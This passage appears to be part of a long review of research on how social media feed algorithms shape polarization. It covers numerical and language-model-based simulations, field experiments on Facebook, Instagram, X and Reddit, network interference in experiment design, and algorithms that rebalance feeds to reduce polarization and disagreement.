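An algorithm can also start with a post and choose its readers. Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization*, simulated about 1,000 users with eight friends each on average. In each step, a random user comes across content with a random position between −1 and 1 and decides whether to post it. In their example, a user at −0.9 who finds content at −0.4 posts it with probability 0.5. The algorithm then delivers the post to each friend with a probability that depends on how far the friend's opinion is from the user's.

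A friend who receives the post shifts their opinion by 0.1, either toward the post (attraction) or away from it (repulsion). The chance of attraction falls steadily from 100% for a post at the friend's own position to 0% for one at the opposite extreme. A friend at 0.2 has a 70% chance of being attracted to the post at −0.4. If a friend is repelled and their opinion is more than 1 away from the author's, they may replace the author with a random new friend.

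When users could replace friends, echo chambers formed only if people posted content regardless of their own views and the algorithm showed posts mainly to friends who disagreed with the poster. The rule for replacing friends probably explains this, because friends who disagreed saw more posts that could repel them and lead them to end the friendship, while like-minded friends saw few posts and stayed connected. When the algorithm showed posts to all friends equally, opinions did not split into two camps.

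Without replacement, opinions split under a wider range of settings, but the camps usually stayed in contact. On a network that already had two well-separated communities, 23 of 50 runs with identical settings ended in echo chambers and the other 27 in consensus, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared their results with three Twitter networks on Obamacare, gun control and abortion. Some simulated populations split into two camps about as clearly as the real ones did, but the simulated camps were closer in size. This is weak support for the model, since many other processes could produce two camps.

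A ranker also determines which authors people see. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users for 30 days with feeds of 12 posts. Users who reacted or commented picked a post from their feed at random, so post quality played no role. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, only 1.8% of posts ever appeared in anyone's feed, compared with 38.5% in a chronological feed and 99.4% with collaborative filtering. The popularity ranker showed posts from only 29% of authors. A post's popularity after two hours almost perfectly predicted how often it would appear later, although that early popularity was due to chance.

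The network affected authors' reach when the ranker filled up to 60% of each feed with posts from followed accounts. Ranking these feeds by popularity brought 74% of posts into circulation but favoured well-connected authors. The best-connected 5% reached up to about 40 percentage points more of the population than when the same feeds were chronological. Global popularity ranking gave well-connected authors no such advantage.

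Users in Morini and colleagues' simulation have no opinions, so it cannot measure polarization. It does show a gap in Zhou and colleagues' model of timelines, which holds each author's share of a topic's posts fixed. In the simulation, that share depends on the ranker and on the author's position in the network. The size of the effects also depends on the number of users. In populations of up to 10,000, the follower network no longer reduced the concentration that popularity ranking causes.

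### Users played by a language model

In all these simulations, a post is a number or a label. Some researchers now use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to write the posts and decide how users respond to them. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 users discussing remote work. Each user has one of 11 opinions between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a tendency to post.

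In each step, one user posts. The program gives the language model the topic and the user's view in words, such as "moderately against", and the model writes one to three sentences. The program delivers the post to the author's contacts. For each recipient, it gives the model the post, the recipient's current view and stubbornness, and whether the recipient knows the author. The model picks one of the 11 views, which becomes the recipient's new opinion. Users have no memory of earlier posts beyond their current opinion. A run lasts 200 steps.

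The researchers compared a platform without recommendations to versions with two kinds. Recommending ties added 200 connections to the roughly 250 that existed at the start. Recommending posts sent each post to four extra people without changing the network. Both raised a post's average audience from about five people to nine. The recommender selected people either by shared contacts or by a method that also favoured similar opinions.

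The polarization measure was the variance of opinions, which is $P$ divided by the number of users and cannot exceed 1. Without recommendations, its final value averaged 0.64 over ten runs. Suggesting ties based on shared contacts raised it by 0.05, the smallest increase, and sending posts to people with similar opinions raised it by 0.12, the largest. Recommendations also raised users' average distance from neutral from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92. The starting opinions imply an initial polarization of roughly 0.2 or less, so most of the increase happened without a recommender.

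With recommendations, users also read more, about 18 posts each per run instead of ten. To separate the effect of reading more from that of the recommendations themselves, the researchers stopped each run with recommendations once its users had received as many posts in total as in the run without them, after 113 steps on average. Polarization was then 0.68 to 0.72, so the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. The smallest of these is no larger than the margin of error for the same condition before matching. The matched comparison is closer to a real feed, which has a fixed number of places for posts.

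More recommendations generally sped up polarization, but very large numbers sometimes led to less polarization than moderate ones, possibly because they put people in contact with opponents. The two kinds of recommendation had similar effects. Polarization also rose by 0.07 to 0.14 on a network with five communities, and it rose in most tests with other topics and language models.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues argue that language models can represent what numerical models leave out. In one test, they added a dismissive sentence to a post in favour of remote work. Recipients who disagreed with the post then moved towards its author by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.23 without the sentence. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, both versions would have had the same effect.

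However, the prompt tells the language model that an agreeing post can strengthen a view and that a dismissive or strongly opposing post can provoke "pushback". The test may therefore have measured how well the model follows instructions. After seeing a post from the other side, simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. In the experiment by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, people showed only weak signs of this repulsion. If the simulated users are too easily repelled or reinforced, the simulation will overstate polarization both with and without recommendations.

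### Changing the feeds of generated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model to test changes to the feed. They created 500 simulated users from an American election survey, giving each one a respondent's age, income, party and interests. The language model then wrote a biography for each user. At each step, one user could post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. The user's timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five much-reposted ones from strangers.

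The users sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follow ties between members of the same party. The top 10% of users had at least 75% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, some of which had perverse effects:

- A chronological order for the strangers' posts made attention much more equal. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the link between partisanship and influence became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more among ordinary ones.
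- "Bridging", which favours posts that show empathy and reasoning, weakened that link and lowered the share of same-party ties to about 87%. But it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.
- Showing more posts from the other party had little effect, because users kept engaging with their own side.
- Favouring posts with few reposts made attention somewhat more equal but did not change the sorting by party.
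- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding biographies, had little effect on the network, although users followed and reposted more when they could not see the counts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their basic platform does not show this, because half of each timeline consists of posts chosen for their reposts. The chronological version is a better test, and it supports their conclusion about sorting by party, which persisted. However, much of the inequality in attention disappeared.

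The users' political views never change in this simulation, so the results concern who follows whom and who gets attention. The simulation may also exaggerate the sorting. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of how descriptions of simulated users affect polarization, cites earlier work in which language models preferred similar others more strongly than people do.

### What comes from data and what researchers assume

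| Simulation | Taken from data | Assumed, or left to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chavalarias and colleagues | Network, opinions, activity, sharing, tone | Opinions change only through sharing; when users unfollow |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Nothing, but compared with Twitter networks | All behaviour |
| Morini and colleagues | Times of day when users are active | Network; random choice of posts |
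| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Nothing about particular users | Network, starting opinions, all responses |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Users' characteristics, headlines | Posting, reposting and following |

In a second paper, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations that used language models. Fifteen had only subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most relied on a single run. When researchers compared simulated posts with real ones, they often compared writing style. Larooij and Törnberg argue that, for testing a feed algorithm, it matters much more whether simulated users react to posts when real users would.

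Evidence suggests that language models are often too easily persuaded. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot barely changed their opinions, while the chatbot's moved clearly towards theirs. *DEBATE* (2025) compares simulated discussions with those of 2,788 people in groups of four. Without extra training, the language models agreed much faster than people did. Training them on human discussions brought them closer to the human results. *PolicySim* (2026) also trains its simulated users instead of only prompting them.

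This tendency to agree seems to contradict the polarization in Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' simulation, but the prompts may explain the difference. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found that networked language models moved towards an accurate consensus and split only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias. Researchers can get consensus or division from the same method by describing users differently, much as the choice of influence-response function determines the outcome of a numerical model. In a numerical model, though, anyone can read the function and calculate its effects.

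The layout of a prompt can change how simulated people behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same description of a player in a cooperation game, written either as prose or as a list. With GPT-5.2, the players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

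Their simulated social network was less sensitive. How often users were active and how much they remembered did not significantly affect how much users kept to their own side. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions within the same side from 54% to 57%. But the users' opinions were fixed, so the test does not show whether opinion change is equally stable.

### The critics' case and the replies

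Larooij and Törnberg's broader objection is that language models make it difficult for a simulation to be useful in either of two ways. A simulation can reproduce a real system closely, which requires detailed data on how particular people behave. Or it can be so simple that anyone can see why the result follows, as in a model of two camps with a few rules. A simulation built on a language model cannot be that simple, because the model has billions of parameters and nobody can fully explain its outputs.

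Ye and colleagues reply that every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices, and that other fields have developed standard checks for this. They propose that researchers vary the prompts, models and network, and match the strength of their conclusions to how well the results hold up. Researchers would need only a few checks to suggest a hypothesis from a simulation, and the most to recommend a policy to a platform. These checks answer the complaint about fragile results, but a result that is stable across prompts and models can still be wrong about people if the models share a bias.

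The other reply is to compare a simulated intervention with a real one. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran 13,835 simulated users through feeds of 40 real posts. Replacing two of the posts with verified news raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the users' actions, and replacing four raised it to 12%. An earlier experiment that added news to real people's feeds found an effect in the same direction, and of similar size for each additional percentage point of news.

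Moving two news posts to the top of the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, raising news to 41% of actions. Li and colleagues compared only the effect of adding posts with the human experiment, not the effect of moving them. A language model also receives the whole feed at once, so it may favor the first items more or less than a person scrolling would.

The comparison is evidence that simulated users can respond to more news roughly as people do. But the outcome was each user's engagement with posts, and the simulated users in one condition did not influence those in another. To check a simulation's predictions about polarization in the same way, researchers would need an experiment that measured how changing feeds affected a whole network.

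## Why experiments on individual users can miss network effects

Researchers have also changed the feeds of real people on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, then asked them about politics. Unlike simulations, these experiments don't depend on a guess about how users respond to posts. But the main ones individually assign users to a changed or unchanged feed, while almost everyone else on the platform keeps their usual feed. They measure the effect of changing one person's feed, and changing everyone's can have a much larger effect, or sometimes a smaller one.

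### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academic researchers on experiments with consenting American users. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers. Three of the experiments changed users' feeds from 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Polarization did not change significantly. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.032 standard deviations,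 which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 users. The researchers predicted the political leaning of every friend, page and group, and for about half of the users they moved all content from sources on the user's own side down the feed. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, or 92 posts a day instead of 143. But the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because the share from sources with no clear leaning rose more. Users also reacted more often to each like-minded post they still saw.

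The researchers measured eight political attitudes and detected no change in any of them, ruling out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. One explanation they give is that only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics, so even a large change in the feed changed little of a person's political information.

The other Meta experiments gave similar results. Cunningham (2023), in a critique of the three feed experiments, reports that removing reshared posts lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations but did not significantly affect polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or turnout in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

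### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers can also change a feed from outside the platform, with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan hostility. The extension moved posts that showed at least four of these down the feed for one group and added such posts to the feeds of another.

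After a week, users who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and users who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. The effects are also oddly similar in size, given that one group's exposure fell by 91% and the other's rose by only 23%.

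Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the two. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those who had used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

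The ranked feed led users who switched to it to follow conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds had a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of users who had never switched. A ranker can therefore change whom people follow, and those changes remain when a platform turns the ranker off.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the independent experiments. An extension changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Participants kept the platforms' ranking or received one of five alternatives. Two favoured posts with constructive language, and one of these also pushed down toxic posts. A third inserted posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties, a fourth replaced political posts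 with ones that both sides should find valuable, and the fifth added news.

Together, the five lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Only two had significant effects on their own: one that also pushed down toxic posts (0.042 standard deviations) and one that added news (0.044). The final survey drew only 3,739 responses, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

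| Experiment | Platform | Length | Change to the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Chronological order | No significant change |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | Facebook | 3 months | A third less from the user's own side | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
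| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Ranking switched on or off | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankers | Lower by 0.027 standard deviations |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The effect that Stray and colleagues found is smaller than 0.032, the smallest effect Guess and colleagues could detect, so a significant result in one study and a null result in the other could reflect the same small effect. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people who regularly saw political posts. About a third of the posts in these participants' feeds were political, so a ranker had much more political content to change than on Facebook.

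### Changing one feed or changing all of them

Interference, the effect of one person's treatment on other people's outcomes, makes it harder to generalize these results to a whole society. The standard analysis of a randomized experiment assumes no interference. In the like-minded experiment, about 11,700 of the 231 million monthly Facebook users in the United States received the changed feed, or about one in 20,000. Someone with 200 friends would have about a 1% chance of having a friend in the treated group.

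Treated users therefore hardly influenced one another or the control group, so the experiment gives a fairly clean estimate of what happens to a person when only their feed changes. But everyone that person hears from still has the old feed and the opinions and habits that go with it. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, those people would change too.

A large two-camp network shows how much this can matter. Suppose the camps have innate opinions 1 and −1. Each person averages their own innate opinion, with weight 1, and their contacts' opinions, with a total weight of 9, of which 0.1 is on the other camp. By the two-camp formula, opinions settle at 0.833 and −0.833. A new ranker then raises the weight on the other camp from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the weight on the user's own camp by the same amount.

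If only Ana gets the new ranker, she averages her innate opinion of 1 with campmates at 0.833, who now have weight 8.7, and opponents at −0.833, who have weight 0.3:

$$\frac{1 + 8.7 \times 0.833 - 0.3 \times 0.833}{10} = 0.800$$

If everyone gets it, the first round of averaging also moves the whole camp to 0.800. But in the second round, Ana's campmates pull her towards 0.800 instead of 0.833, and her opponents are closer too, so she moves to 0.772. The camp keeps moderating and settles at 0.625.

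| Who gets the new ranker | Treated users | Untreated users |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.833 |
| One user | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Half of each camp | 0.700 | 0.729 |
| Everyone | 0.625 | – |

The experiment on one user measures a change of 0.033, 16% of the full change of 0.208. If researchers assumed that everybody would move as Ana did, they would predict an 8% fall in polarization $P$, when the actual fall would be 44%.

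A larger sample doesn't fix this. When half of each camp gets the new ranker, the untreated half also moderates because its contacts have changed. The two groups then differ by only 0.029, slightly less than in the experiment on one user. Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced ranking with random posts in an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. A sample that large can detect tiny effects, but Kalra still randomized users individually.

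In this example, the experiment on one user finds the following share of the full effect:

$$\frac{1+2c'}{1+w}$$

Here $w$ is the total weight of a person's contacts and $c'$ is the new weight on the other camp. With $w = 9$ and $c' = 0.3$, the share is 1.6/10, or 16%. If the contacts' total weight were 1, it would be 1.6/2, or 80%. How much an experiment on individual users misses depends mostly on how strongly people's contacts influence their opinions.

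These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of its size on any platform. The example concerns opinions, while most of the experiments measure feelings towards a party, which may spread differently. But spillover between users can be large in practice. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite an experiment that let Facebook users share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

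### When an individual experiment overstates the effect

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect interference to make most estimates too small, but acknowledge that it can also make them too large. Overestimates can occur even in the two-camp network. Suppose a new feed gives the other camp a weight of 6 out of 9, so that two-thirds of what people read comes from their opponents. If only Ana gets this feed, her opponents stay at −0.833 and her opinion moves to −0.15, on their side of zero. If everyone gets it, her opponents also moderate, and she settles at 0.08. The experiment on one user would overstate the effect by 30%.

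In this network, the bias reverses when the other camp makes up more than half of a person's contacts by weight. Real feeds seem to be far from that point, since even the treated users in the like-minded experiment got only 28% of their posts from the other camp.

An experiment on individual users can also overstate an effect when authors adapt to the ranker. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, the blogger squidgetx (2023) describes a company that switched off ranking for a small share of its users for a few weeks. Those users scrolled past more posts and spent less time on the platform, which made ranking look valuable. But authors on a ranked platform can post as much as they like and rely on the algorithm to pick out the best. In *Randomized Experiments Can't Always Detect Equilibrium Effects*, squidgetx argues that much of the mediocre content this produces would not exist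 on a platform that had never ranked posts.

The same could apply to the chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues tested. Users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those sources were still publishing for a ranked feed. If Facebook dropped ranking altogether, publishers would change what they post and how often, and an experiment on a few thousand readers cannot show those changes.

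### Critics and replies

Cunningham compares the results of the three Meta feed experiments, all below 0.03 standard deviations, with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which he puts at 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. The experiments changed each participant's feed for about six weeks before the average survey answer, but left the feeds of their friends and family unchanged. Allowing for such differences, he guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as the measured one. He concludes that the results are compatible with social media having caused all of the growth. His multiplier doesn't quite support that, because 20 times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, about half of the growth.

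Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause. Affective polarization had been rising for about two decades before social media existed, between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent rise. He argues that these facts are better evidence on the question than the experiments are.

Another objection, from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, is that removing a cause need not undo its effect. They compare the experiments to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. This objection fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that switching the ranker on changed opinions but switching it off didn't change them back.

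The evidence is not conclusive. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. In the like-minded experiment, the effect did not vary with how many years people had been on Facebook, although it might have if the platform's influence had accumulated. But the researchers wrote that their design could not capture the effects of earlier use, and that reducing like-minded content might lower polarization less than increasing it would raise it.

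The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that these experiments study the wrong people. In his view, social media most affects those who produce content, because they respond to the likes and shares they receive. A politician whose angry posts do well will write more of them, even if an experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand readers.

Stray and colleagues accept that their design cannot estimate what would happen if a platform changed the feeds of all its users. They expect that effect to be larger than the one they measured, because less polarized users would share less polarizing content and people who post would adapt to the new ranking. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. It also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading.

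Another dispute concerns the control group in the Meta experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which altered the control group's feed in the middle of the experiment. Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period, so the changes may account for a considerable part of the difference.

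According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that their results were always relative to the algorithm Facebook used at the time and that their overall conclusions still stand. Meta said it had been open about the measures. The researchers' reply describes the experiment fairly, but it means the experiment does not show how the ordinary Facebook feed compares with a chronological one.

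Researchers' dependence on the company remains an issue. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Later, in July 2026, UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticised a newer paper from the collaboration because its participants were volunteers and Meta's systems made every measurement. Twelve of the newer paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees.

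### Randomizing whole communities

To measure the effect of changing everyone's feed, researchers need to change the feeds of people who influence each other. In graph cluster randomization, they divide the network into groups with many ties within them and few ties between them, then randomly assign each group to the new feed or the old one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies have long used this method to test products, although the academic experiments with Meta randomized individuals. Researchers have also randomized by forum on Reddit and by municipality.

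The method becomes less accurate as the groups become more connected to each other. Suppose researchers give the new ranker from the earlier example to one community that contains members of both camps, in a much larger network. If other members account for 90% of each member's contact weight, the members settle at 0.697, which is 66% of the full effect. If they account for half, the experiment measures only 28% of the full effect. To measure 95%, researchers would need a community with 99% of its members' contact weight inside it, and few groups on a platform like X are likely to be so closed.

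Grouping also costs precision, because people in the same community tend to resemble each other, so each additional person in a group provides less new information. If the correlation between members' answers is $\rho$ and researchers survey $m$ people per group, the variance of the estimate is higher than with individual randomization by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose researchers can survey 20,000 people and $\rho$ is 0.02. With 200 communities of 100 respondents each, the factor is about 3, so the smallest effect they can detect is 1.7 times as large as with individual randomization. With 20 communities of 1,000, it is 4.6 times as large. If the communities contain 90% of their members' contact weight, the effect is about four times as large as in the experiment on one user. The design with 200 communities would then have a much better chance of detecting the effect than individual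 randomization, and the design with 20 a slightly worse one. Larger communities usually contain more of their members' ties, so reducing interference usually means losing some precision.

A variant measures the spillover itself. Researchers give the new feed to half the members of some communities and to nobody in others, then compare the untreated members of both. If the communities in the example were completely closed, untreated members would be at 0.729 in the partly treated communities and 0.833 in the untreated ones, and the difference would come entirely from other people's feeds.

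All of these designs need time for the effects to spread. In the two-camp example, even if everyone received the new feed on the same day, half of the change would take four rounds of averaging and 90% would take about 14. Nobody knows how long a round lasts on a real platform, and people who post may take longer to adapt than readers. Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment was probably long enough for its effects to settle, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. But that estimate doesn't include the changes that would spread through the network if everyone's feed changed.

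A platform could also introduce a new ranker one region at a time and compare regions that have it with those that don't yet. This staggered rollout requires no permanent control group. Researchers have similarly used Facebook's early spread across American colleges to study its effect on mental health. But social ties cross regional borders, and the comparison ends when the last region gets the ranker, which may be before opinions have settled. If the company chooses the order of the regions or changes something else during the rollout, as Facebook did in 2020, researchers can also mistake other differences for the ranker's effect.

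Only the platform can run most of these experiments. A browser extension reaches only the volunteers who install it, who rarely make up a whole community. A company can change the feeds of an entire community, but then it experiments on people who never agreed to take part. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the stakes justify the cost and difficulty, and suggest coordinating such experiments at the European Union level.

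Researchers can also run a cheap experiment to measure how one person responds to a changed feed, then use a network model to calculate what would happen if everyone's feed changed, as Keijzer, Mäs and Flache did with their estimates of how people respond to arguments. The result depends heavily on the model. In the two-camp formula, the effect measured in the individual experiment must be multiplied by 1.25 if people give their contacts a total weight of 1, and by 6.25 if they give them a weight of 9.

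Researchers could measure this multiplier directly by running an individual experiment and a community experiment on the same change. In the example, the individual experiment would find an effect of 0.033 and the community experiment would find 0.208 if the communities were closed, which gives a multiplier of 6.25. That multiplier applies only to that change. If the platform raised the weight on the other camp to 2 instead of 0.3, the correct multiplier would be 2, and researchers who reused 6.25 would overestimate the effect by a factor of about three.

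## Ranking feeds with a network-wide goal

Community experiments could show whether a new ranker lowers polarization. To design such a ranker, researchers set a target for the whole network, usually a lower $P+D$, and calculate which changes to individual feeds would bring the network closer to it. GDPM, the algorithm by Zhou and colleagues, does this by changing the mix of topics in each feed. Other methods change how often users see particular accounts, and some do not require prior knowledge of users' opinions.

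### Reweighting the accounts a user follows

Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi (2023), in *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement*, let a platform decide how often each user sees each account they follow. Influence runs one way, from the followed account to the follower. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of user $i$'s feed that comes from account $j$, opinions settle where

$$z_i = \tfrac12 s_i + \tfrac12\sum_j w_{ij}z_j$$

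Everyone therefore gives half their weight to their innate opinion and half to their feed. The platform can change the shares, but each user's shares must still add up to 1, and the platform cannot add accounts the user doesn't follow.

The goal is to minimise $P+D$. Because a two-way tie now appears as two one-way ties, the formula for $D$ includes a factor of one half. Cinus and colleagues compute $P$ as the sum of squared opinions, which is correct only if the average opinion is zero. They centre the innate opinions on zero, but one-way influence can shift the average of the expressed opinions. The sum of squares then exceeds $P$ by $n\bar z^2$, where $n$ is the number of users and $\bar z$ is the average expressed opinion. So the method also penalises shifting the average opinion to one side, which a platform might want to avoid anyway.

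The algorithm is a projected gradient method and, like GDPM, works in rounds. In each round it moves the shares in the direction that lowers the index, then sets any negative shares to zero and rescales each user's shares to add up to 1. It usually needs fewer than ten rounds, even for a network of two million users.

### How the network goal becomes a score

The gradient, meaning the list of how much a small change in each share would affect the index, contains one number for each pair of viewer and author. A ranker could use this number as part of a post's score. If we rearrange the formula that Cinus and colleagues give, the effect of giving account $j$ a slightly larger share of user $i$'s feed is

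$$\tfrac12\,(z_j - t_i)^2$$

plus a term that is the same for every account $i$ follows. The platform should therefore favour the accounts whose opinions are closest to $t_i$, a target opinion that it calculates for each user. The rest of the network affects $i$'s ranking only through this number. It takes into account everyone who listens to $i$, everyone who listens to them, and so on.

For a user with no followers, the target is $t_i = (m_i - s_i)/4$, where $m_i$ is the average opinion in the user's current feed. Suppose Ana has no followers, her innate opinion is 0.8, and her whole feed comes from an account at 0.9. Her target is 0.025, so the platform should show Ana accounts near the centre. The table gives her contribution to the index when she sees only one account. This contribution is her squared opinion plus half her squared gap to the account.

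| Opinion of the account Ana sees | Ana's opinion | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| −0.9 | −0.05 | 0.36 |

Reading an opponent moves a user closest to the centre but leaves a wide gap between her opinion and what she reads, which counts as disagreement. In the basic model with two-way ties, by contrast, a little extra contact lowers the index most when it is between the two people who differ most.

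The same trade-off makes the problem non-convex, unlike GDPM's. Suppose Ana's innate opinion is 0 and she follows one account at 1 and another at −1. If she sees both equally, she stays at 0 and contributes 0.5 to the index, all from disagreement. If she sees only one of them, she moves halfway towards it and contributes 0.375. Each one-sided feed scores better than the balanced feed between them, so the algorithm could settle on either side depending on where it starts, and in general it may miss the best solution.

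For a reader with no followers, the lowest index always comes from a feed with a single account, because any variety of opinion in the feed adds to $D$. Cinus and colleagues describe their aim as balancing relevance and diversity, but their index does not reward diversity within such a reader's feed.

### Comparison with simple rules

Cinus and colleagues tested the method on two Twitter networks built from retweets, one about the Brexit referendum (7,281 users) and one about vaccination in Italy (10,829 users). They used software to estimate users' opinions from their tweets, then ran the model backwards to obtain innate opinions. They measured success as the fraction by which $P+D$ fell from its settled value under the original feeds. That fraction was 0.28 on the Brexit network. The other rows of the table show three simple rules that favour certain accounts.

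| Accounts the feed favours | Change in $P+D$, Brexit | Change in $P+D$, vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | −28% | −30% |
| Neutral accounts | −19% | −23% |
| Accounts with opposing views | −20% | +4% |
| Popular accounts | +2% | +0.4% |

Favouring opposing views worked about as well as favouring neutral accounts on one network but made things worse on the other, probably because the accounts furthest from a neutral reader are the extreme ones. Favouring neutral accounts was the most reliable simple choice, which is consistent with the targets for readers with few followers.

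On the other networks, which all had synthetic opinions, the algorithm lowered the index by between 7% and 46%. Cinus and colleagues also report reductions of about 80%, but those are relative to a population in which nobody influences anyone. On the Brexit network, the reduction from that baseline is 82%, but averaging over the original feeds already gave 75%.

They present the method as a slight nudge to people's feeds, but they got these results without limiting how much the shares could change. They also tested limited changes and report that the algorithm still beat the simple rules in polarized, segregated networks when it changed "only 75% of the weights", which is a lot for a slight nudge.

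### When the platform doesn't know people's opinions

In the method of Cinus, Kuroki and colleagues, the platform does not know people's innate opinions. It tries an intervention, observes a single number for the resulting polarization and disagreement, and uses that number to choose the next intervention. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. The method aims to keep regret low, where regret is the total shortfall compared with choosing the best intervention every time.

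One number per attempt can be enough because $P+D = s^\top(I+L)^{-1}s$ is a weighted sum of the products $s_is_j$ for every pair of users, and the platform knows the weights because it knows the network. Each intervention changes the weights and so provides one equation about the products. The $n^2$ products all come from $n$ opinions, which is why the paper's title refers to "low-rank" matrices.

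Reversing the sign of everyone's opinion leaves every product unchanged, so the platform could learn which users are on the same side but not which side each user is on. It would still need to measure $P+D$ after each intervention, which it cannot do from its logs.

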